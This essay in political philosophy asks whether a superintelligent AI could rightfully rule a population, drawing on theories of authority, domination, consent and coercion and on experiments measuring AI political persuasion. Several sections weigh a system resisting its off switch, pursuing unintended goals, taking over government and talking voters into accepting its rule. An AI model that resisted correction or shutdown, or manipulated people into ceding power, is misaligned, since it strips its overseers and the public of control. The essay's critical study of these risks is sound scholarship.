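The best reply is that Raz requires more than knowledge for authority. The dentist has no authority over whether her patients eat biscuits, because they may reasonably prefer to decide that for themselves and because advice is usually enough. Advice is not enough for antibiotics. If each of the 10 million people decides alone when to take them, resistant infections spread to people who were careful. The population needs one rule that nearly everyone follows, and it makes sense for the body that knows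 most to write it.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), that Raz gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Suppose a man who can never save money would do better by obeying a certain financial adviser. He has good reason to do what she tells him, but she has no standing to demand it, and he does not wrong her by spending his money. Misusing antibiotics seems different, because a farmer who does so endangers her neighbours, and they can demand that she stop. But that standing belongs to the neighbours, so someone still has to explain how the system came to exercise it for them. The legal explanation is fairly simple. As *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) points out, authority in law always depends on a norm of some legal system that confers the power. A parliament could pass such a norm, but that would not settle whether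 it had the moral right to do so.

The political scientist Robert Dahl attacked guardianship, the ancient idea that those who know best should rule. In Rost's summary, Dahl argued that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than is practically possible, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. This argument works well against philosopher-kings and party committees. But a superintelligence might have enough knowledge, and the case against guardianship would then have to rest on something else, perhaps doubts about its virtue. A machine has no relatives to favor, but it might have goals that its builders never intended.

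Another possible explanation is the kind of knowledge that ruling requires. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) observe that reasonable people disagree about what ought to be done, whether such questions have a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. Proving the answer would justify acting on it, but nobody can, so democrats hope to justify decisions by giving everyone affected a say. A superintelligence might eventually work out ethics as it works out chemistry. The farmers would still have no reason to accept its conclusions unless they could check them, and ethical claims can't be tested with anything like a randomised trial.

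Democracies may also be better at finding right answers than they look. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters almost never meet these assumptions. Voters who all asked the same superintelligence for advice would be even further from meeting them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues instead that a varied group reasons better than any single expert, but Rost notes that she is thinking of experts whose minds work much like everyone else's.

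Most people think that an election binds the losers even when the winners are wrong about policy. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's service conception cannot fully explain this, because democratic authority does not depend only on the quality of the results. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also concludes that Raz's normal justification condition is the wrong test for a democracy. Supporters of AI rule can reply that democracies have less authority than people suppose. But they would then have to accept that the loser of a fair election may ignore any law he could improve on, which is a serious objection to the service conception.

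### The kind master

Pettit's worry about domination remains even if the system is wise and good. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, illustrates it with a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave still watches the master's mood and adjusts his behaviour to it. If the system left the farmers' schools alone but could close them at any time, the farmers might drop a lesson they feared would lead it to do so.

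Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whom Hamilton discusses, think that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own and so cannot be masters, and because they remove officials' discretion, moods and prejudices. This argument is convincing for a fixed formula that calculates a pension, but much less so for a system that pursues goals and chooses its own means, which looks like an agent in every way that matters to Pettit. Sparks and Jayaram also require that citizens have equal influence over the people who run the algorithm, because otherwise it may just transmit the will of its makers.

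Other philosophers, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, defend the older view that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, a power that its holder will certainly never use removes no choices, so the farmers would lose little if they could be sure that the system would leave their schools alone. Pettit would answer that they still teach by its permission. It is hard to say how much that permission matters if the harm will never come, but the argument that the farmers would lose little works only if they can be nearly certain how a system more intelligent than anyone who might check it will behave.

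Pettit allows for interference that people welcome. An alcoholic may thank a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. A population could similarly ask a system to hold it to a long-term plan, such as paying down a debt. But the friend becomes a master if he keeps the key after the alcoholic has recovered and asked for it back.

### Reasons, authorship and visible equality

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only when its holders use it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. They must also justify it with reasons that citizens can follow, which Rawls called public reason. Rost distinguishes two ways a superintelligence could fail to meet this second condition. Its reasoning might be opaque because engineers lack the tools to read it, a problem that better tools could fix. Or it might be incomprehensible, so that people could not follow it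 even with full access. A diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page opinion by a judge, because the two have the same kind of mind.

People might still be able to check the system's reasons. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but checking them takes one multiplication. Similarly, the system might discover a policy by methods nobody could follow, then give a short argument for it that anyone could follow. Abiri suggests other substitutes for a full explanation, including stable published principles, plain-language letters giving reasons, and a channel for contesting decisions. These would help the region's litigants a good deal. But a system with superhuman social skills could write a persuasive letter supporting almost any decision, so citizens would need reasons they could check, and not all policies have them. Lazar adds that justifying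 a decision shows only that it was permissible, not that the right body made it in the right way.

Jürgen Habermas held that a legitimate law must be traceable to discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost concludes that a superintelligence would fail this test even if everyone understood its laws, because it stands outside that discussion. Its defenders could point out that it might interview all 10 million people before drafting a law, which no parliament has ever done, and that most citizens of large democracies have never written any law, while regulators write much of it. Both points are fair, but being interviewed about a law is not the same as writing it, and citizens of a democracy can at least replace the people who write their laws. If the 10 million debated, amended and adopted the system's drafts themselves, the system would be drafting laws rather than ruling, and Habermas's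 objection would largely disappear.

Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality, the requirement that institutions treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Suppose the system spends half as much per head on flood defences for the farmers as for the region. It may have a good, impartial reason, such as the height of the land, but if the farmers cannot follow that reason, they cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals. If everyone has one vote, the farmers can see that they are equals in at least that respect.

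The best reply to Christiano is that nobody would have a vote on final decisions, so no person would rank above any other. This is a real advantage over the philosopher Jason Brennan's proposal to restrict the political participation of incompetent voters, which puts some citizens above others, provided that nobody secretly built their own preferences into the system. But people would be equal because none of them had any power, as the subjects of an absolute monarch mostly are, rather than because they all shared in it.

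### Rost's six conditions

Rost's April 2026 paper combines many of these objections into a framework of six conditions for giving an artificial system a role in government. Rost tests each condition on a human institution, then applies all six to a hypothetical superintelligence.

| Condition | What it requires | Human case | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible basis for the right to rule | Software that advises judges on sentences | Fails, and needs new theory |
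| Accountability | Openness, answers and real sanctions | Central banks | In doubt, though better technology might help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest its decisions | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It holds only powers that lower levels cannot use well | EU parliaments' right to object to draft laws | Fails, though better design might help |
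| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, though better design might help |

The human cases show that unelected power is tolerable when somebody outside can judge how well the job is going, or at least can refuse advice. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but required warnings about its limits and did not let it determine a sentence. Central banks publish minutes and testify to legislators, who can see whether inflation is on target and can replace the people in charge. A Roman dictator had a six-month term and a mandate to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis in 16 days and resigned.

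The superintelligence that Rost then considers is far more limited than the one governing the 10 million. A constitution confines it to a defined task, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Human governments keep everything else, can suspend or dissolve its role, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost also assumes that it sincerely tries to do its job. It still fails four conditions:

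- **Legitimacy.** Citizens cannot assess reasons they cannot comprehend. Judging by results does not avoid the problem, because the system may be the only party able to tell whether the statistics capture what people care about.
- **Non-domination.** The usual cure for domination is to reform the institution. If the danger comes from the gap in ability, there is no institutional fault to reform.
- **Subsidiarity.** Legislatures hand over more tasks because the system does them well, emergencies justify others, and boundaries blur. A mandate over drug safety could spread to hospitals and then to diet.
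- **Resilience.** If a single system does the work, its breakdown affects everyone at once.

Rost thinks that independent review of the system's mandate could help limit the spread of its powers, and that several systems checking one another could help with breakdowns. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder problems, because nobody has a theory of what counts as justifying a decision to people who cannot follow the reasoning. It is also unclear what it means for people to contest a decision made by a system that vastly outperforms them.

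In human institutions, a strong check can make up for a weak one. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's models can still question and replace its governor. Rost argues that under a superintelligence the checks weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate what it does.

### Central banks and courts

Rost treats each condition as necessary, so a proposal that fails any one is inadequate. Human institutions would fail by that rule, and Rost concedes that they do not meet all six conditions perfectly. The European Commission can keep a draft law after national parliaments object to it. In 2012, it withdrew a proposal on the right to collective action that twelve parliaments had opposed, but said this was because the proposal lacked support among governments. Central banks make decisions that few voters could explain, and voters cannot directly dismiss the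 banks' governors.

Rost mentions constitutional courts but doesn't apply the framework to them. They would score well on reasons, because they publish opinions that lawyers can criticize in detail, and badly on sanctions, because judges often serve for life or for long terms. People can overrule them by amending the constitution, but that may take a generation. The United States Supreme Court struck down the federal income tax in 1895, and the amendment that allowed one took effect only in 1913. If every condition were necessary, such courts would have no right to their powers, and we would learn little about AI in particular from an AI system's failing the test.

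It makes more sense to treat the conditions as matters of degree. Superb results might then make up for some lack of transparency, and the system might still have a right to govern. Rost's argument that the checks weaken together then matters more than the count of four failures out of six, because good results can compensate for poor explanations only if people can confirm the results without relying on the system. Shoppers can check a central bank's results by noticing prices, but people would have no such independent check on a superintelligence that both ran the economy and produced the economic statistics.

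The framework is also partly circular. Rost answers the charge that conditions from democratic theory were bound to condemn such a ruler by pointing out that the same conditions give varied results for human institutions. But Rost also defines a gap in ability as "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the checks to work, so it is partly true by definition that the checks fail under a radical gap. Whether a given system has passed that point in a given job needs evidence. A system working in drug safety may not have passed it, as long as independent hospitals keep running trials, but one controlling a whole economy very probably would have.

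### Would an off switch be enough?

Pettit objects to what a master could do, so a real power to stop the system might answer his objection, but it would have to work against a system capable of resisting it. Rost considers several ways people might get this power. The system might sincerely value being corrected, or might conclude for itself that accepting correction keeps people's trust. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Or it might be built so that it could not resist however capable it was, though nobody has shown how to do this. If people can stop the system only because it lets them, they still depend on its goodwill, as a slave depends on a master's, so only a constraint the system could not overcome would fully satisfy Pettit.

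Even a working off switch can be useless if people depend too heavily on the system. If hospitals, food deliveries and banks all run on it, turning it off might kill thousands of people, and everyone would know that nobody was going to do it. People would also have to know when to use the switch, though much of their information about the government might come from the system. To keep the option open, they would need doctors who can work unaided, statistics from an independent office, and some practice in overruling the system on smaller decisions. All of this would mean accepting worse results if the system does each of these jobs better, and voters would be tempted every year to give it up.

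It also matters who controls the switch. If a company does, the company dominates everyone. If the 8 million control it by majority vote, the farmers are subject to their neighbours' power instead of a machine's, which may or may not be better for them. Pettit's standard is that citizens should share control equally over those in power. A local switch that removed the system from the region's courts would be worth far more to the region than 15 per cent of the votes on a national switch.

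Some legal theorists, including Evan Fox-Decent, treat government as a trust, in which officials hold power for the people's benefit. On this view, people need not have chosen their trustee, but they must be able to end the arrangement. A system might meet that standard if the 10 million could switch it off in practice, without unbearable hardship and with a fair share of control for each group. Such a system would probably not count as domination either. But it would no longer have final authority, since people could overturn whatever it did. Its right to act would come largely from their decision to leave it running, which they could do without having agreed to its rule.

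## What would count as consent to rule by such a system?

People can leave a system running because they are busy or afraid, without agreeing to its rule. Consent is more definite, and it can make permissible an act that would otherwise be wrong. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) gives the example of borrowing, which would be stealing without consent. If the region had agreed to the system's courts, it could hardly complain that the system had imposed them. Teslo finds it hard to see where the consent of most of humanity comes into a handover at all. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as consent.

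### Saying yes in person

Locke held in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody comes under political power "without his own consent". The clearest kind is express consent, such as the oath an immigrant takes on becoming a citizen, but most people never take one. Seventeenth-century kings could not have asked every subject for express consent. A superintelligent system could ask all 10 million of its subjects in a day, so it would have no practical excuse for not asking.

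People could agree to a superintelligent system's rule without validly consenting to it. By Singh's criteria, people consent validly only if they do so openly and freely, are mentally fit, pay attention, and have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. The party asking must not mislead them or hold them in subjection. A system that already ran the hospitals and courts would struggle to meet the last of these criteria, because everyone it asked would depend on it. It would do better to ask before taking power. Singh also describes how people accept software licences that they don't understand and can't negotiate, and millions of people could accept the system's rule in the same way.

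Locke also thought that people cannot consent to become slaves, because nobody has absolute power over his own life to give away. Life under a benevolent system need not resemble slavery, but a permanent handover would also give away unlimited power. On Locke's view, even the 8 million who accept the system could probably authorise only a limited government that they could later remove.

### The man carried aboard asleep

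Since few people had sworn an oath, Locke added that people consent tacitly when they own land in a country or even travel on its roads. Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults* explains that, on this view, a tax passed by a bare majority does not simply take the minority's property, because the minority chose to live in that society. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected, in Singh's summary, that this leaves the idea of consent empty, because people who refuse live under the same government, on the same terms, as people who agree.

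In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume gave the classic reply to the claim that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared treating the labourer's staying as consent to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. He added that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people think they owe allegiance by birth.

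Under a singleton, nobody in the region could move abroad, so staying would be no evidence of consent. If an outside country would take them in, staying would be slightly better evidence, though the farmers could refuse consent only by abandoning their land. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Any of the 8 million who had moved to the system's territory from elsewhere might be in that position.

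Silence can still be real consent in the right setting. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), imagined a company chairman who announces a new time for a meeting and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons drew out the conditions that make this work:

1. People know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do so.
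3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

Merely living in a country meets hardly any of these conditions, and Simmons concluded that very few people have consented to any state. The system could meet the first four by writing to every household and allowing 90 days for a one-word reply. Whether it met the fifth would depend on what happened to people who objected. If objectors lost access to hospitals, many people would keep quiet out of fear.

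A defender of the system could use Simmons's conclusion against its critics. If Denmark governs without most people's consent, it seems unfair to require a machine to have it. Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he thought it so rare that there had to be others, and he pointed to people's need for order. That need gives people a reason to put up with an existing government whose collapse would be dangerous. It gives them much less reason to replace a working government with a new kind of ruler, and there is still time to ask them before a handover. Simmons also thought that people without political obligations still have ordinary duties not to harm their neighbours. Those duties would apply to the movement if its rival system were dangerous.

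### Can 8 million agree for 10 million?

Hume noted that after the English Revolution of 1688, a majority of 700 people settled the change of monarch for nearly 10 million. He thought most of the 10 million were content, but they had been given no choice, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. A referendum in which 8 million of the system's 10 million subjects voted yes would be far better evidence of consent, but it would not show that the other 2 million had consented.

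Locke believed that once people have each agreed to join a community, a majority may decide for all of them, because a community that needed unanimity could hardly ever act. The 8 million could therefore bind the region only if its people had earlier agreed to let a majority settle this kind of question. They may have accepted majority rule on taxes and roads but not on whether to end majority rule permanently. Locke also held that a legislature may not hand its law-making power to anyone else, since the people appointed it only to make laws, not to choose new lawmakers. On that view, a parliament could not authorise a handover, however large its majority.

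Peter Singer argues in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973) that someone who takes part in a vote leads others to believe that she will accept the result, and so takes on an obligation much as if she had consented. This seems right for a club that votes on where to have dinner. If it also holds for a vote on a handover, the movement would be obliged to accept the result if it campaigned for a no, and its safest choice would be to boycott the vote. Singer's argument is strongest for ordinary votes, because the losers can try again.

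### Approval given afterwards

Perhaps people could approve later, once they know what the system's rule is like. Britain joined the European Communities in January 1973 without a referendum, and in June 1975 67 per cent of voters chose to stay. Those voters had some experience of membership and could have voted to leave. Their approval gave Britain's membership a much better basis from then on, though it did not mean they had consented in 1973.

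Hume wrote that people usually obey a new ruler from fear, while the ruler watches for any sign of revolt. Over time they get used to the ruling family and come to regard usurpers as their lawful princes. They then consent willingly, but only because they believe the family's long hold on power has already given the prince a right to rule. Their consent is a result of his power, so it cannot be the source of his right to rule.

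A superintelligent ruler that ran the schools and supplied the news for 20 years could expect this kind of approval almost regardless of how it governed. Later approval is worth something only if people could have formed a bad opinion of the system and acted on it. Because the farmers have their own schools, they might be among the few whose approval would still be informative.

### What wiser people would want

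Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under stated conditions. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would almost certainly agree if she could. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that this kind of reasoning cannot create a contract. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was worth far more. That gives nobody the right to take it for $100 on Wednesday. The surgeon's reasoning also no longer applies once the patient is awake, because the surgeon can then ask her. The farmers can be asked too, so the reasoning does not apply to them either.

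Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so in that sense he wants box B.

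Three things would make the AI more cautious. "Spread" means the AI cannot predict what someone would want. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict one another. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is today. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Under these rules, the region, with 15 per cent of the population, might well protect its courts, while the farmers, with 2 per cent, would have less weight. But while finishing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that these rules might not belong in the first version of the AI. That version's main task would be to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a constitution,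 a different AI or nothing at all.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. If its programmers wrote in their own principles, every group with different principles would have a reason to stop them or to build its own AI first. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers, cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. The American would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that each side could accept from the other. That advice might be to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world. The al-Qaeda programmers expect a better-informed humanity to embrace Islam and the American expects it not to, so neither side needs to fight over the design.

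This proposal is ingenious, but it works best when people disagree about what is true. The region's wish for its own courts does not depend on what better-informed people would believe, and the region could lose those courts if most of humanity would prefer uniform law. Everyone would also have to trust the programmers. Yudkowsky admitted that their choice of starting point might greatly affect the outcome, and that he did not know whether even cautious projects would find something to fight over.

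Consent also has to come from the person concerned, so even an accurate prediction that they would agree is not enough. A man who correctly predicts that a woman would agree to marry him still needs her to agree, and if she says no, he cannot appeal to what she would have said with more education. Yudkowsky himself wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests. He thought different precautions apply to a machine, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. A superintelligence might have neither fault, but it would still need people's actual consent.

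The wiser person might also be hard to recognise. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who worries about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical game. If the farmers knew as much as a superintelligence could teach them, they might no longer be religious, and their present selves would see that as a loss. Yudkowsky thought that any good future was bound to contain things that would horrify people today. He considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the outcome and answer yes or no before the AI acted, but everyone else would have to accept that person's answer. Yet in *What I Think, If Not Why* he wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf.

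The best defence of the idea is that an AI must have some goals, and nobody could get billions of people to agree on them in advance. Extrapolation might then be a fairer way to choose them than letting a company decide. It could also help the system find proposals that people were likely to accept, though the system would still have to make those proposals and accept a refusal.

### When the one who asks is very persuasive

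Asking people directly is less of a safeguard if the system can talk them into saying yes. The largest experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how far this might go. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes. The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that a model set up to be as persuasive as possible would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

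Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Packing a conversation with claims that someone could check helped most, but the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. In the most persuasive setup, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, however. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. An honest system might therefore persuade people just as well.

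AI is now also more persuasive in writing than skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. People were also very poor at noticing false claims, as whether they felt their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation.

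A signature may be even easier to get than a change of mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So a system could collect millions of signatures for its rule without persuading many of the people who doubted it.

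Unlike in ordinary life, people in these experiments were paid to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against their users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, these arguments would have moved the vote by about one percentage point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. The covert method had few chances to work, since the chatbot never mentioned the policy to 40 per cent of its targets. A government can avoid this obstacle by putting its own future on the agenda and inviting every voter to discuss it.

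Elections between well-known candidates may be harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her. More computing power alone doesn't seem to make models irresistible either. The 2025 *Science* experiments implied that a model trained with 100 times as much computation would gain only about three points, and the researchers thought there might be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded. So nobody has shown that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone of anything, though it would not be limited to nine minutes of text and could keep trying for years.

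Consent can be valid even when someone has been persuaded to give it. A doctor who explains the evidence for an operation may change a patient's mind, and the patient's consent is better for it. Consent is in doubt when the persuader could have obtained either answer. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each person's existing view, and the open conversations shifted the views of both supporters and opponents. If the system could persuade voters to accept or reject its rule with equal ease, the result of a referendum would depend on which side it argued for, so the vote would add nothing to its right to govern.

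### Tests for a vote

The organisers of a vote could test beforehand whether the result would depend on who did the persuading. They could draw two random groups of a few thousand citizens, let the system argue for a handover to one group, and let an equally capable AI argue against it to the other. If both groups reached much the same verdict, it would probably reflect the proposal itself. If each group followed its persuader, the organisers should not hold the vote. The test would require a second AI that the system did not control, which might not exist after a handover.

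Voters would also need information from people who don't depend on the system. A simple warning about AI persuasion can help too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans and told some of them that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the effect on their opinions by about half, without significantly reducing their general trust in AI. Half of a very large effect is still large, so the system should probably not campaign at all. If it must answer questions, limiting the speed and length of its answers might help. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to the pace and message length of coached debaters, its advantage over them disappeared. The same limits might not work on a superintelligence, which might need fewer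 words to persuade people.

The vote must offer a real alternative. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte seized power in France on 2 December 1851 and asked voters to approve his rule less than three weeks later, with his opponents in prison or in hiding. By the official count, 92 per cent said yes, but the only alternative to him was the unknown. A fair ballot on the system's rule would include the option of keeping the existing government, still in working order, and perhaps that of giving the system a limited role in medicine or tax. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that AI systems used in public debate offer several options rather than one. It also warns that if an AI produces a consensus by persuasion, people skip the deliberation that makes an agreement binding. The ballot would also have to be secret from the system, which may be difficult if the system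 can guess each person's vote from what else it knows about them.

Holding a second vote about a year later would allow some of the effects of persuasion to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the debating experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A yes vote repeated after a year without campaigning would be much better evidence of what people thought. The delay would achieve little if the system kept trying to persuade people during it, and a second vote is no safeguard when the ruler controls both votes. Bonaparte held another vote in November 1852, on whether to make him emperor, and about 97 per cent voted yes.

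Finally, people need to be able to withdraw their consent. They cannot know in advance what life under a superintelligent ruler will be like, so at first they can agree to little more than a trial. That agreement means more if they can end the trial, so they would need an off switch they could use without suffering serious harm. A handover that passed all of these tests would have a far stronger claim to consent than most governments have ever had. But only the people who voted yes would have consented, and the region that voted no could still say it had not.

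### Children and later generations

Children could not vote, and people born later could not object. Locke thought that a father cannot bind his children by his own agreement, and that a child is born a subject of no country. Hume replied that human generations overlap, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, so the young have to accept the constitution they find if government is to be stable. With about 100,000 births a year, about 2 million of the system's subjects would have been born since the vote after 20 years, as many as the original dissenters.

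Ordinary constitutions have the same problem, but later generations can amend them. Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, when, he calculated, most of the adults who had made it would be dead. Under a similar rule, the system would lose its power every 19 years unless people voted to renew it. This would respect the young better than one permanent decision. But they would have grown up under the system, and if it had also taught them, their vote to renew it would be the kind of approval that Hume described.

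Extrapolation does not solve the problem either. Yudkowsky noticed that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might turn the baby into something that was never human. He preferred to let the predicted wishes of humanity as a whole decide such cases, which would mean adults choosing for children, as they do now. The farmers also choose for their children when they keep AI out of their children's medicine. If they object that the children have not consented to the system's rule, they face the same question about their own decision.

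### What people say now

Polls are a poor substitute for a vote on handing over government, but they give some idea of where opinion might start. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes both people who might accept the technology after good tests and people who never would, and the two groups would probably vote differently on a handover.

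The survey was also about building such an AI, and someone could welcome a superintelligence that cured diseases but refuse to let it make laws. To measure consent to its rule, pollsters would have to ask whether an AI should have the final decision on laws even if no election could remove it. They would also have to ask again after respondents had heard both sides, since many people have probably never considered the question.

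## When may people who refuse be forced to comply?

If a dozen people in the region were growing a virus that could kill most of the 10 million and refused to stop, almost everyone would want the police to break down the door, even if the group had never agreed to any law against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think coercion is always wrong, because no society seems able to function without some of it. So the 2 million's lack of consent does not by itself protect them from force. But the reasons for stopping the virus may not apply to the farmers' schools, the region's courts or the movement's rival system.

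### Hobbes on order

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war in Britain. He argued that without a power strong enough to overawe everyone, people live in constant danger even if most of them are peaceful. Nobody can tell which neighbour will attack, so it makes sense to strike first, and the neighbours know this too. Promises don't help much, because whoever keeps a promise first can't be sure the other side will too. A sovereign who punishes attackers and promise-breakers makes it safe to be peaceful. Hobbes thought people would set up such a sovereign out of fear of one another. Anyone who had voted against it would have to accept the result or remain in a state of war with everyone else.

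This is a good argument for some effective government, which lets even a farmer who wants only to be left alone plough his fields instead of guarding them. It is a much weaker argument for one particular ruler, since the region would also keep order through its own courts. Hobbes feared that divided authority would lead to civil war, but Scotland has kept its own courts and much of its own law since its union with England in 1707. The movement is a rival for supreme power, which is what Hobbes feared most.

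Locke replied that people would be foolish to escape from polecats and foxes only to be eaten by a lion, by which he meant an absolute ruler. Hobbes had a partial answer, because he believed even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or with help. A king therefore had reason to treat his subjects carefully. A superintelligent ruler may have no such reason, so Hobbes's argument needs a limit on what the ruler may do with its power.

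### Mill on harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill proposed a limit on any ruler, including a majority. His harm principle holds that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though other people may argue or plead with him.

An adult farmer who refuses the system's cancer treatment may die, but her refusal would not harm anyone else in Mill's sense, so the system may only try to persuade her. If she has a deadly infectious disease, the system may make her stay at home. Bad judgments by a region's courts would mostly harm its own residents, but a court that let a factory poison a shared river would also harm people downstream.

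Even harm to others does not always justify coercion. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, and that society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If people left the system for a better rival, the system would be in the losers' position. To justify stopping people from leaving, it would have to show that the rival was dangerous, not merely popular.

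Mill's discussion of poisons suggests how to treat things that are both useful and dangerous. He would ban a poison only if murder were its sole use. Otherwise, sellers could label it and record the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the purpose. A register of the largest AI computers would apply the same idea and let the movement go on writing ordinary software. But a register deters poisoners because they expect a trial, so it would not deter someone whose weapon would leave nobody able to hold a trial.

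Mill exempted children from his harm principle, along with people he called "barbarians", whom he thought a despot could legitimately rule in order to improve them. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, so he had real colonial subjects in mind. A superintelligence might think of all adults as parents think of a ten-year-old, and the second exemption would then let it force them to do almost anything for their own good. The harm principle would protect people from such a ruler only if that exemption were dropped and adults counted as competent whenever they could run their own lives, however much more intelligent the ruler was.

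### Kant on using force to stop force

Kant also rejected forcing people for their own good. He wrote in *The Principles of Political Right* that "No one has a right to compel me to be happy" in the way someone else thinks best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*, a ruler who does so treats citizens as children who cannot tell what is good for them.

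Kant argued in *The Science of Right* that force may stop people from hindering others' freedom. From this he concluded that every right includes permission to compel anyone who violates it. For example, if a gang blocks the only road to the farmers' market, the police who clear it restore the farmers' freedom to use the road, even though they take away the gang's freedom to block it.

This explains what force is for, but not who may use it. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein (2009) reads Kant as saying that one party's will can never be a law for everyone else. People may defend their own bodies, but enforcing claims to land or contracts requires a public authority that acts in everyone's name. Even good people would need this authority, because without it one party would be imposing its judgement on another, however wise that party was. On this view, a superintelligence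 gains no right to enforce its rules by being wise, benefiting people, or knowing what they would have agreed to.

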